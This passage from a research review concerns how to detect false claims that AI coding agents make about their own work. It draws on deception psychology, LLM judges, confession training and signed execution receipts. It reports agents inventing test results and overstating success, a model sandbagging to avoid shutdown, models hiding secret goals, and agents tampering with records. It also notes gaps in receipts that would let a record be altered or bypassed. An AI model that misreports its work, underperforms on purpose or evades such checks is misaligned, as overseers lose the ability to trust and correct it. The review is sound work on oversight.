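All these tests were artificial in some way. Yang and colleagues instead studied conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects. Their 339 disputed claims, which the agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported, fall into eleven subtypes:

| Category | Subtype | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | Wrong quantity | 11 |
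| | Wrong account of an action | 13 |
| | Wrong result of a check | 21 |
| Misattributed evidence | Wrong source | 3 |
| | Wrong object, such as another feature | 13 |
| | Wrong version of the work | 12 |
| Overstated success | Part of the work is missing | 110 |
| | The work fails under a promised condition | 71 |
| | A partial result serves as proof | 56 |
| Faulty explanations | Unproven cause | 25 |
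| | Wrong technical rule | 17 |

Some claims belong to more than one subtype. The collection also favours errors that users noticed, so it probably underrepresents false claims that are hard to detect.

In most of these cases, the agent did real work and had real details to report. One agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). The fix existed, but the agent wrote it more than an hour after the project had merged the pull request. Another agent listed seven places where it said it had added a pop-up explanation. In one, it had added only the supporting code, so users would never see the explanation.

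*When lies are mostly truthful* (2025), a study of lies that people embedded in largely true accounts, found only a few linguistic signs of deception, often with small effects. False claims in an agent's report may be even harder to detect from the wording, because a single wrong word can be the whole error. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page. Nothing about that phrase suggests that the list actually had a "Load more" button.

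A false claim is easier to spot from the text when the agent states its evidence and then claims more than that evidence supports. If an agent writes "the start-up test passed with a mock client, so the plugin will work", a careful reader can see that the conclusion doesn't follow. Readers could catch some of the 56 claims that treated a partial result as proof this way. But they would be judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which CBCA and RM don't measure.

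#### How common the claims are, and what they cost

Of the 435 reports behind Yang and colleagues' figure of 37%, 273 had no unfaithful claims, 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. Most reports with any unfaithful claim therefore had more than one. These counts include every subtype of unfaithful claim, so the share of reports with false work claims is likely to be much lower.

Dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long disputes raised the average. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably about the faulty software rather than the false report.

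#### What a current model can find

Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector uses GPT-6 Astra to look for the kinds of error in their list. They compared it with the same model asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Both had access to the transcript. About a fifth of the 2,356 claims tested were unfaithful.

| Method | Unfaithful claims caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with one question | 59.7% | 78.8% |
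| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |

Even the simple question worked much better than the results from Advani's judges would suggest. A stronger model is probably part of the reason, though the tasks and measures also differ. The gap between the rows suggests that a good judge still benefits from detailed instructions. Some of FaithDetector's errors were false alarms over reasonable inferences. In one case, it rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file.

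The two methods differ in several ways, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the list of errors. It also has no condition in which GPT-6 Astra reads only the report. That condition would have directly measured what a current model can learn from the wording, and it would be easy to add because the reports are already annotated.

### Checking a text against known facts

Some methods that appear to judge a text by its wording depend on knowing the truth. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's answer against the facts in its instructions. It is based on Information Manipulation Theory, according to which people usually mislead by distorting true information instead of inventing everything.

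DECOR uses a language model to split the instructions into single facts. It gives each fact a weight w from 1 to 3 (decisive). It then scores how far the answer omits the fact, falsifies it, avoids it by changing the subject or obscures it with vague language. Each of these four scores is 0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1, and their average is the fact's manipulation score, m. The score for the whole answer is the weighted average:

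M = Σ(w × m) / Σw

Suppose DECOR is used to assess an agent's report that all tests passed. The facts are that the agent ran no tests (weight 3), that it edited two files (weight 2) and that the project is in Python (weight 1). The report omits and falsifies the first fact, which gives m = (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. If the report handles the other two facts acceptably, the weighted average is M = (3 × 0.5) / 6 = 0.25.

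Cai and colleagues tested DECOR on 600 answers to prompts that pressured a model to mislead, such as one that gave a financial adviser a reason to play down risks. With GPT-4o doing the analysis, the AUC was 0.935, compared with 0.899 when they simply asked GPT-4o whether the answer was deceptive. With Claude Opus 4.6 doing the analysis, the AUC was 0.974. Splitting the instructions into facts improved the results, and so did weighting those facts. On conversations with several turns, the AUC was only 0.654. That estimate is rough because the test had 47 conversations, but an agent's run resembles a long conversation more than a single answer.

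M would also be too low for long reports that are mostly accurate. If the agent in the example had also reported ten other facts of weight 2 accurately, M would fall from 0.25 to about 0.06, although the false claim about the tests would be just as serious. Flagging any report that badly distorts a single decisive fact would avoid this but would probably cause more false alarms.

DECOR's high score on single answers also depends on having the facts. The prompts in that evaluation contained the true information, so DECOR could check the answer against it. A user's request to an agent can't include whether the agent ran the tests, because nobody knows that until the agent has finished. DECOR would have to get that fact from the transcript, so it can't help a user who has only the report.

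## Does questioning the agent help?

A user who has only the report can still question the agent about it. Psychologists have good reason to question people, because unprompted accounts contain little that the credibility criteria can assess. Vrij and colleagues report that truths and lies differ only slightly in such accounts. Truthful people leave out much of what they know when they first tell a story. They may not realise how much detail the interviewer wants, or may need help remembering it.

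A poor interview makes this worse. An interviewer who keeps interrupting with specific questions gets only fragments, even from a truthful witness. If the witness answers "yes" to "Was he wearing a dark jacket?", the answer adds a detail that came from the interviewer.

### How interviewers draw out a difference

Most of the techniques begin with open recall, in which the interviewer asks the person to report everything they remember and doesn't interrupt. The interviewer may then play a Model Statement, a recording of someone describing an event in great detail, and ask for the account again. This produces more information than asking for "as many details as possible", probably because an example is easier to follow than an instruction. Truth tellers should add more than liars, who want to keep their stories simple.

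The interviewer can then ask unexpected questions. Liars prepare answers, but they can't anticipate every question. Someone who has invented a dinner with a friend may have an answer ready about the food but not about where the other diners sat or who chose the restaurant. A truthful person can answer both kinds of question from memory. Some interviewers also make answering harder, for example by asking for the events in reverse order.

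The last technique, Strategic Use of Evidence, requires the interviewer to know something already. In an example from Vrij and colleagues, investigators have video of a suspect collecting a package from a deposit box at a railway station. They first ask for a free account without mentioning the station. A guilty suspect will probably leave it out. They then say they have information that the suspect was there recently, and reveal the time, the package and the video only later. A liar who left out the station has already contradicted the evidence, and one who then changes the story also contradicts their first account.

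### How large are the gains?

Vrij and colleagues group the Model Statement, unexpected questions and more demanding tasks under the name Cognitive Credibility Assessment. In a meta-analysis of 25 studies, these techniques increased the difference between truth tellers and liars by d = 0.42 compared with a standard interview. In a second meta-analysis, which covered 23 studies, observers judged 60% of statements correctly after such interviews and 48% after standard ones. Observers who knew which features to look for judged 76% correctly.

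The size of these gains is disputed. Brennen and Magnussen describe a reanalysis of the same data in which the advantage was much smaller and the most favourable results came from the least reliable data. The critics also objected to unusual results in the comparison groups. The 48% is a plausible example, since it is below chance. If those observers had scored 54%, which is typical of untrained judges, the gain would have been 6 points instead of 12.

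Holding back evidence has stronger support. A meta-analysis of eight studies found an effect size of 1.06 for how well statements agreed with the evidence. In those experiments, the researchers made sure the interviewer had useful evidence, so the figure doesn't apply where there is none. The research supporting each technique also comes largely from a few laboratories, often those of its developers.

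Brennen and Magnussen still recommend a free account followed by late, gradual disclosure of the evidence as the best current advice for practitioners. They reason that a contradiction shows that at least one statement is wrong, so nobody has to judge how a truthful person would sound.

### Would the same techniques work on an agent?

Open recall should help honest agents, because an agent that left a failed first run out of a two-line report can describe it when the user asks for a full account. The other techniques depend more on human limits. Telling events backwards is not obviously harder for an agent whose tool results are still in its context, and a Model Statement could give a dishonest agent a better template for its report.

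Unexpected questions are more promising because software can ask them repeatedly. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can return a model to an earlier point in a conversation and replay it in different ways to look for inconsistencies. Of the two hypothetical agents that reported "141 passed, 1 failed in 38.2s", one had run the tests and the other had not. A user could ask each agent ten times, always from the same point, which test took longest. If the real output included each test's duration, the first agent should give the same answer every time. The second has to guess, so its answers may vary.

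Questioning an agent can help only if the question concerns something its report left out. An agent that invented the figure "38.2s" would repeat it perfectly, because the figure is now in its context. Even when the question covers something new, consistent answers don't prove that the agent did the work, since a model can make the same plausible guess ten times.

Users can also hold back evidence. In the Antigravity case, the user could have asked where the new test files were before revealing that a search of the disk had found none.

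### Asking unrelated questions

Pacchiardi and colleagues developed a form of questioning with no close human equivalent. They counted an answer as a lie if it was wrong and the model answered the same question correctly under normal conditions. After a suspected lie, they asked the model 48 fixed, unrelated yes/no questions. Some were about lying in general, some were factual, such as "Is Venezuela located in Asia?", and some were ambiguous or meaningless. They reset the conversation after each question so earlier answers couldn't affect later ones. A logistic regression then estimated from the pattern of answers whether the model had lied.

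They instructed GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, either to lie or to be honest, and trained this detector on its answers. The detector's AUC was nearly 1 on new questions of the same kind. It was 0.76 in role-plays where lying served a goal, such as selling a dog with health problems, and 0.42 when the model had agreed with a user's wrong answer. Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers raised the 0.42 to 0.74.

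The detector seems to measure whether the model is disposed to keep lying. Its scores correlated with the chance of a lie in later replies (0.84 to 0.96). It gave false alarms when a model had instructions to lie but hadn't yet done so, and it missed lies when the model was told afterwards to be truthful. This seriously limits its use on work reports, because an agent can invent one test run and answer everything else accurately.

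Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the method on newer models in *Did you lie?*. They trained a new 50-question version for each model and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.50. The method still worked when models were told to lie about trivia, and it tended to work better on more capable models.

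Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on trivia lies to 0.50 on denials by models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide something. One model deliberately did badly on maths questions in English and denied it. Another behaved as if the user were a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. The AUC on these denials was 0.62, so a better threshold might have raised accuracy slightly.

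The method was also close to guessing when Cooney and colleagues produced the gender denials with written instructions instead of training, so training was not the only cause of its poor results. It may therefore be better at detecting lies about trivia than at detecting a model's lies about its own conduct, which are more like false claims of having done work.

### Asking "Did you lie?"

Pacchiardi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when they asked "Did you just lie?", and that it stood by its lies in more than 80% of its answers to various follow-up questions.

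Some later models do far better. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected lies that open-weight models told under pressure. In one setting, a model playing chess learned that it would be shut down if its rating rose too high, and then chose a poor move. Hopkins and colleagues asked the models afterwards whether they had lied. The largest, Qwen3-235B, reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, and smaller models were near chance.

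Models did better when asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. The basic third-person version also allowed an explanation, while the basic direct version allowed only a single letter. Still, the result suggests that a model detects its lies mostly by reading the conversation, as any other reader could. Hopkins and colleagues also found that models sometimes defended their lies when questioned within the chat.

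Training Gemma to answer the question raised its AUC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies it had trained on, but only to 0.70–0.75 on other kinds. The labels were also uncertain, since about a quarter of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information.

Asking an agent about a particular run is also different from asking how it usually behaves. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a description of a situation and predicted how they would act. Their predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they did, and understated their harmful behaviour. A user therefore learns very little by asking an agent whether it ever invents test results. If the user asks about the run it has just finished, the agent can at least check the record of that run.

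### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to make admissions more reliable by training them separately from ordinary answers. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method, which it tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

1. The model answers the user, and a grader scores the answer in the usual way.
2. A further message asks for a confession, which lists everything the answer should have done, assesses whether it did each thing, and notes any uncertainty.
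3. Another grader scores the confession only for honesty.

The second score never affects the first, so a model that cheated in its answer keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

In OpenAI's example, the user asked for a letter with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences, but the sentences weren't those lengths. It then admitted in the confession that it had not complied. The false counts resemble an invented test result, because in both cases the reader is given evidence of a check that would have failed.

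*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model shouldn't learn to deceive the grader of its confession as well as the grader of its task. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a coding task and a 50% chance of tricking the task grader. Tricking the grader then has the higher expected reward. Confessing is easier than solving the task, because the model only has to point out the trick and the confession grader only has to check it. If an honest confession succeeds more than half the time, it has a higher expected reward than a second trick with a 50% chance of working.

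One experiment supports this argument. OpenAI used the same weak grader to score a model's answers and confessions on word-count tasks. The model's answers increasingly fooled the grader, but the model eventually confessed to nearly all its failures.

#### What the 4.4% means

OpenAI reports that, on average across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of runs. Because this is a share of all runs, the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be one in ten cases if the model misbehaved in 44% of runs, and four in ten if it misbehaved in 11%.

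OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion or from errors the model hadn't noticed. Confession training should therefore work better when an agent has invented a test run, which it can recognise by looking for the command, than when it has skipped a folder of files without realising. Listing each objective and the evidence for it might make the agent notice the gap, but these results don't show whether it would.

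Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit plainly that it had failed an objective, and less likely to say it was unsure. When it had not misbehaved, it mostly said so or didn't raise the matter, both before and after training, so it was not just learning to confess to everything.

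Results got worse on one test, in which the model deliberately gave wrong answers because a high score would have prevented its release. It often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why. This would matter less in a work report, where the user mainly needs to know that the agent never ran the tests.

These tests gave the model reasons to misbehave, but OpenAI didn't choose them to make it lie in the confession. Some of the improvement may come from more thorough answers rather than greater honesty. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested a harder setting, in which agents had secret goals and instructions to hide them. After training on 770 examples of admitting factual errors, the agents usually revealed those goals under questioning, which untrained agents almost never did. The questioning also distinguished them from agents with no secret goal.

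### What is an admission worth?

When a user disputes a claim, some models defend it, as o3 did with its invented laptop, and others back down. Yang and colleagues' developer conversations can't show how common each response is, because the researchers chose cases that ended in an admission.

An agent may also falsely confess because the user seems to want a confession. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, which had no hidden goal, 22 yes/no questions about hidden goals and training. It falsely confessed on four. It answered "yes" when asked if it had a "hidden objective" and "no" when asked if it had a "secret objective", so the wording alone could change the answer. On 11 questions about deliberate underperformance, it falsely confessed on three and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on six. Gemma 3 27B and two open-weight models from OpenAI confessed on none.

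Another version of Llama 3.3 was trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scores its answers. It denied that training but falsely confessed to a secret plan to take over the world. A model that has something to admit can therefore still make a false admission.

Questioning quickly becomes less useful as more honest agents falsely confess. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents make a false claim in their reports, and 90 of them admit it when challenged. If 2% of the 900 honest agents also confess, 83% of the confessions are correct, but if 20% of them do, only 33% are correct.

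#### A control for compliance

To find out whether an admission reflects knowledge, researchers need to challenge agents that really did the work. They also need to vary how strongly the question suggests an answer. These invented figures show the share of agents that would say they had not run the tests:

| Question | If answers reflect knowledge: tests run | If answers reflect knowledge: not run | If answers reflect compliance: tests run | If answers reflect compliance: not run |
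|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you run the tests?" | 2% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| "I don't believe you ran the tests." | 2% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

An experiment that asked only the second question, and only of agents that had skipped the tests, would find an admission rate of 90% in the first case and 80% in the second. These rates are similar, but in the second case the admissions contain no information. Real agents will probably fall somewhere between the two cases.

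Cooney and colleagues used a similar control. They asked the model that hid its belief about the user's gender whether it also knew the user's age or hair colour. With a work report, the questioner could dispute one claim that the transcript supports and one that it contradicts. The agent should answer before it makes any more tool calls. Otherwise it could run the tests after the challenge and truthfully say that they had passed, which would hide that its original claim was false.

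Researchers could also give the same transcript and question to a different model. Barak and colleagues want to know whether models confess more accurately about their own runs than about another model's. If they don't, someone who has the transcript gains nothing by asking the agent instead of another reader. A user without the transcript might still gain from asking the agent, because it may be the only reader available.

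## Can checkable details and execution records settle the matter?

The Verifiability Approach (VA) is based on how much of an account an investigator could check, whereas most credibility criteria concern how the account sounds. Brennen and Magnussen compare two alibis for a burglary. One suspect says she was alone in her kitchen, which is hard to confirm or refute. The other says she was on the number 25 bus, where the driver may have seen her or a camera may have recorded her.

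### Details a liar would rather avoid

VA assumes that liars face a dilemma. They want to give plenty of detail because people tend to believe detailed accounts, but an investigator who checks a false detail could expose the lie. One solution is to add details that nobody can check, such as a song that came into the liar's head on the way home. *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* points out that these details make a false account look more like a true one under RM. VA is meant to avoid this problem by discounting them.

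Coders first mark the same kinds of detail as in RM, such as what the speaker saw and when. They then decide which of these an investigator could check. Vrij and colleagues list four kinds of activity that make a detail checkable, and each has a rough equivalent in an agent's work:

| Activity | Example from a witness | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Done with a named person | Lunch with a colleague | A step shared with a subagent that has its own log |
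| Seen by a named person | A neighbour at the door | A step that the user approved |
| Recorded | Camera footage | A tool call in the transcript |
| Leaves a trace | A phone call or a shop receipt | A changed file or a new database entry |

Coders don't always require a name. In one statement about buying a sandwich, they counted the person at the counter as a witness because the time and place were enough to identify that person.

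Two meta-analyses from 2021 found that truth tellers gave more checkable details than liars. *The Verifiability Approach*, by Palena, Caso and colleagues, pooled 20 comparisons with 1,532 participants and found an effect size of 0.42. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* pooled 28 comparisons and found 0.49, with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.74. An effect size of 0.49 gives an AUC of about 0.64. The two meta-analyses probably drew on many of the same studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

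Neither meta-analysis found that liars give more uncheckable details than truth tellers, so there is little sign of the padding the theory predicts. The second also found that the effect was larger for alibis but smaller when participants had an incentive to seem credible, which is a concern because real suspects have a strong incentive.

### Does knowing the method help liars?

Coaching can help liars meet the CBCA criteria, but VA's developers expected the opposite for their method. A liar who learns that an investigator will look for checkable details can add some only at a greater risk of being caught, while a truthful person can mention the cashier or the bank payment. Investigators can therefore announce the method in advance through the information protocol, which tells speakers that someone will check their details and asks them to include checkable ones.

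Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014), in *The verifiability approach*, tested this with 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who had not. About half received the warning before writing a statement. The warning led the truth tellers, but not the liars, to give more checkable details. Vrij and colleagues report a pooled effect size of 0.80 for studies that used the protocol, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71.

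Until recently, nearly all the evidence came from VA's developers. A review found 13 published reports, each co-written by at least one of the three developers. Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues therefore published a plan and then independently repeated the informed half of the experiment in *The verifiability approach to deception detection* (2021). Of their 72 participants, 34 stole an exam on a Dutch university campus and 38 went about their normal business. All then wrote an alibi for the previous 15 minutes, knowing that the interviewer would look at whether the details could be checked.

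| Measure | Truth tellers | Liars | Effect size d | d in the original experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable details | 7.2 | 3.8 | 0.50 | 1.14 |
| All details | 24.8 | 17.6 | 0.80 | 1.56 |

The main prediction held, but the effect was less than half the original size. The shorter time on campus may have given truth tellers fewer checkable things to report. Independent replications also tend to find smaller effects than original studies do.

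In both experiments, counting all the details separated the groups better than counting only the checkable ones, so Verschuere and colleagues ask whether coding for checkability is worth the effort. One argument for it is that a coached liar can easily raise the total by inventing details, such as a song. Their experiment can't test this argument because it had no uninformed group, so it couldn't measure the effect of the warning.

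The warning also has to be believable. Only 33 of the 72 participants thought it likely that anyone would check their details. A liar who expects no check can safely invent a named witness, and someone who counts checkable details without checking them would score that witness as a sign of truth.

### From counting details to looking them up

Nearly every statement in an agent's report about its own work is checkable in VA's sense, because tool calls leave records. The true and invented test reports in the earlier hypothetical pair gave the same file path, clock time and test results, so VA would give them the same score. There is also no good evidence that agents avoid checkable claims for fear of discovery. The Antigravity agent, for example, invented tests that were easy to check.

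Psychologists count checkable details partly because checking them is slow. An investigator may have to find a cashier or obtain camera footage. A program can directly check an agent's claim that it ran a test by searching the transcript for the command, which takes milliseconds. Credibility then depends on whether the details match the record, and one mismatch on an important claim outweighs any number of checkable details.

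The information protocol is still useful as an instruction. A user can tell an agent to give the exact command behind each claim and say where to find its output. This helps as long as it makes the claims easy to look up, even if it doesn't deter the agent from inventing them.

### How an execution receipt works

A transcript is a good record only if nobody has changed it. An execution receipt is a record of one tool call, made and signed by the software that runs the tool. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system of receipts called NabaOS. If a coding agent used it to run the billing tests, the steps would be:

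1. The agent requests the test command. The runtime, which is the software around the model, runs it.
2. The runtime computes a hash of the input and another of the output. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing even one character of the data gives a different hash.
3. The runtime extracts set facts from the output, such as "141 passed" and "1 failed", and notes the time and duration.
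4. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, and stores it.
5. The model receives the test output and the receipt's ID. Its instructions are to attach an ID to each factual claim in the report and to mark whether the claim is direct tool output or an inference.
6. A checking program looks up each ID, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts.
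7. The user sees the report with labels that range from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded".

The signature is a code computed from the secret key and the contents of the receipt:

signature = HMAC(key; ID, tool name, input hash, output hash, time)

HMAC is a standard way to make such codes, and nobody without the key can produce a valid one. Suppose an agent edited the billing file and listed the tests but never ran them. It would have receipts for the edit and the listing. If it reported "141 passed, 1 failed" under a made-up ID, the lookup would fail. If it cited the receipt for the listing, the checking program would find no passes or failures there.

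Basu writes that changing the recorded number of results would invalidate the signature, but the published signature formula doesn't include that number or the extracted facts. Someone who could edit stored receipts could therefore change either without invalidating the signature. The output hash would help to expose the change only if the runtime had also kept the original output. Adding the missing fields to the signature would fix the problem.

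Basu prefers receipts to zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove cryptographically that a particular model produced a particular text. These proofs can take minutes per query, and they would not expose an invented test result, because the model did produce that text.

### How well do receipts catch false claims?

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 short scenarios in four languages. In 1,200 of them, Basu inserted one of six kinds of error into a correct response. NabaOS caught 91% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean responses. It added 12 milliseconds per response and no extra model-call charges. For comparison, Basu tested a small classifier that used features of the response, such as the number of claims. The classifier caught 68% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the clean responses.

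| Inserted error | Caught with receipts | Caught by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% | 60% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% | 71% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% | 72% |
| A web source that the agent never opened | 78.4% | 58% |

The six rates for receipts average 87%, but the paper gives an overall rate of 91%. The two figures should match because each kind of error appears in 200 scenarios, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

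Invented tool calls were also probably easier to detect in the test than they would be in real use. Basu inserted a reference to an ID that didn't exist, which a simple lookup can expose. A real agent may write "I ran the tests" with no ID to look up. NabaOS treats a response without tags as ungrounded, which is cautious but would also flag honest agents that forget the tags. Between 8% and 15% of responses lacked them, depending on the model.

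#### Checking ordinary sentences

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a system that doesn't require the agent to tag its claims. A separate program sits between the agent and its tools and signs a receipt for every call, recording whether the call succeeded, failed, was rejected before it ran, or crashed. Only a successful call can support a claim that something is done.

A small language model then searches the agent's reply for claims of completed actions. It ignores negations, conditions and quotations, so "I have not sent the email" should need no receipt. For each remaining claim, the system looks for a successful call that matches both the kind of action and its target, so a receipt for editing one file can't support a claim about another.

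Maxwell tested Epistemic Guard on 250 stored cases and on 60 new runs with real tool calls, some of which were deliberately made to fail. The table also shows two reduced versions of the system and two older LLM judges that had access to the list of executed tools. The counts for the new runs were calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Stored cases: false claims caught | Stored cases: false alarms | New runs: caught (of 26) | New runs: false alarms (of 34) |
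|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Guard | 96.7% | 10.2% | 25 | 13 |
| Without receipts | 97.5% | 27.3% | 25 | 24 |
| Receipts with simple word rules | 30.3% | 3.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B as judge | 87.7% | 14.1% | 26 | 12 |
| Phi-4-14B as judge | 100% | 26.6% | 26 | 21 |

On the stored cases, Epistemic Guard was right 93.2% of the time, several points better than either judge. On the new runs its accuracy fell to 76.7%, slightly below Mistral's 80%, though that difference could easily be chance. Its main advantage there was that it needed less computing power, taking about 9 milliseconds per reply on an ordinary processor, compared with 72 for Mistral on a graphics card.

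The two reduced versions show that the system needs both receipts and a reliable way to identify what the agent is claiming. Without receipts, it caught as many false claims but wrongly flagged far more honest ones. With receipts but only simple word rules, it missed most false claims because it didn't recognise them as claims.

In six of the 13 false alarms, the system didn't recognise that the tool's name matched the claimed action. The other seven were honest reports of failure, in the form "attempted X, but failed", which the system split at the comma, treating the first half as a claim of success. Maxwell accepts many false alarms because each leads to only one request to rewrite the reply, whereas a missed false claim could corrupt later work. But asking for a rewrite after an honest admission may also push agents to leave the admission out.

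If the published rates held in ordinary use, precision would be:

| Test that supplied the rates | Precision if 10% of reports are false | Precision if 2% are false |
|---|---|---|
| NabaOS, inserted errors | 72% | 32% |
| Epistemic Guard, stored cases | 51% | 16% |
| Epistemic Guard, new runs | 22% | 5% |

The last row depends on only 34 honest replies, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 55%. Basu and Maxwell each tested their own system on cases they had largely assembled themselves, so independent tests could give quite different results.

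### Tracing a claim through a long run

A receipt can confirm one action, but many claims depend on a chain of them. "The fix works" might depend on an edit, a rebuild and a test that ran after both. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that arranges the record of a run as a graph, so that a reviewer can work backwards from a claim.

The lowest layer contains the original messages, tool calls and results. The next groups them into units of work, such as one command with its output, and adds the files, tables and plots that the agent used or made. The top layer groups these units into phases, such as inspecting, editing and validating. Labelled links between the parts show, for example, that a command produced a file or that a test checked the file. If an edit has no link to a later check, the reviewer can see that the agent may never have tested it.

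In Kim and colleagues' tool, ordinary software extracts the records from the transcript, but a language model decides how to group and link them. A missing link could therefore be the fault of either the agent or the language model. Reviewers can open the original records in the dashboard to find out which. Kim and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a data analysis and a coding task, but these examples don't measure how often the links are right or how much time reviewers save.

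Results from another field suggest that linking claims to evidence is difficult. Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, had an AI agent decide whether evidence supported 2,335 written claims from fact-checking collections. It correctly identified the relation between claim and evidence 67.6% of the time. It sent back 1,270 of the 1,435 claims that had a problem, but also 295 of the 900 that the evidence supported. Claims about an agent's own run should often be easier to check, since "I ran the tests" needs only one matching command, but claims such as "the plugin is ready" are more like the ones in this test.

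### What a record can miss

When an agent leaves something out of its report, there is no false claim to check against the receipts. NabaOS can detect a tool call that the report omits, such as a failed test run, but not a call that the agent should have made and didn't. To detect a missing call, the software needs a list of the required work, and few tasks come with a list as clear as the folder in a file review. There, the software could compare the folder with the files the agent opened and add "175 of 221 files opened" to the report.

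Records must also be out of the agent's reach, because METR's investigation of OpenAI agents found that some tamper with them. Epistemic Guard holds its signing key in a separate program and links each log entry to the one before it, so that deleting or reordering entries breaks the chain. In Maxwell's tests, it rejected all 200 altered receipts. But if the key is in a file on the same computer, any program running under the same user account may be able to read it. Maxwell therefore recommends a separate account or container for the signing program.

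Receipts also cover only the tool calls that pass through the signing software. Many coding agents can run almost anything from a command line. If the command line bypasses Epistemic Guard, a test run will leave no receipt, and an accurate report of it will look false. Even when there is a receipt, it can't show that the tool's output was correct. If a faulty server replies that it has saved a file when it hasn't, the receipt will record a success.

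#### Genuine tests that check too little

The work may be wrong even when the record is complete and honest. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents on 73 tasks taken from the histories of real software projects. In each task, the agent builds one feature in 2 to 10 stages, extending its own earlier code. Hidden tests check every stage. The agent never learns the results, but it can write and run its own tests.

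The agents' last test run passed in 73.8% of stages. A receipt would have confirmed those passes, but only 52.7% of those stages also passed the hidden tests. The hidden-test pass rate was 50.4% across all stages, which implies about 44% for stages that didn't end with a passing test run. A genuine pass was therefore only slight evidence that the work was correct.

One reason is that the agents seldom retested their earlier work. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage, they never noticed the error. They passed the hidden tests for new behaviour in 22.6% of stages that followed a failure, compared with 70.2% after a success. An agent that misunderstands a requirement may build the same misunderstanding into its test, though these figures don't show how often that happened.

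The effect builds up over a long task. The strongest agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages but completed only 49.3% of whole features. A receipt for the plugin's 19-millisecond start-up test would have shown that the test ran, but not that it was adequate. Users who want to know whether the software works need tests that the agent didn't write.

### Where wording still has a role

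When receipts exist, wording isn't needed to choose which reports to check, because a check takes 12 milliseconds and 1,000 reports can be checked in 12 seconds. Wording is more useful when there are no records, or when the remaining questions need slow and expensive review.

Sometimes the user has only the report, for instance because another company ran the agent or nobody kept the log. Basu suggests substitutes for receipts, such as reopening every cited web page, repeating calculations and comparing important facts with an independent source. These checks add 200 to 500 milliseconds, and they work only if the report gives enough detail to repeat them. Checkable details are therefore valuable even if they are no more common in true reports than in false ones.

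A user can also check a random sample of the details. Suppose a report contains 20 checkable details and 4 are false. Checking 5 at random has a 72% chance of finding at least one false detail. If only 1 of the 20 is false, the chance is 25%. Spot checks are therefore reasonably likely to expose a largely invented report, but they will often miss a single false sentence.

Where records exist, the slow part is judging whether the agent's tests were good enough, because a person or a strong model has to read the tests and compare them with the task. The wording of the agent's report can help them choose which runs to review. Reports that claim more than their stated evidence supports should be among the first, along with those that claim a full review without saying what they covered.

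A company could also use receipts to label its agents' reports as true or false, train a detector on the wording of those reports, and apply it to runs that left no records. It would first need to check a sample of the unrecorded runs by hand, because they may involve different tools and tasks from those in the training data.
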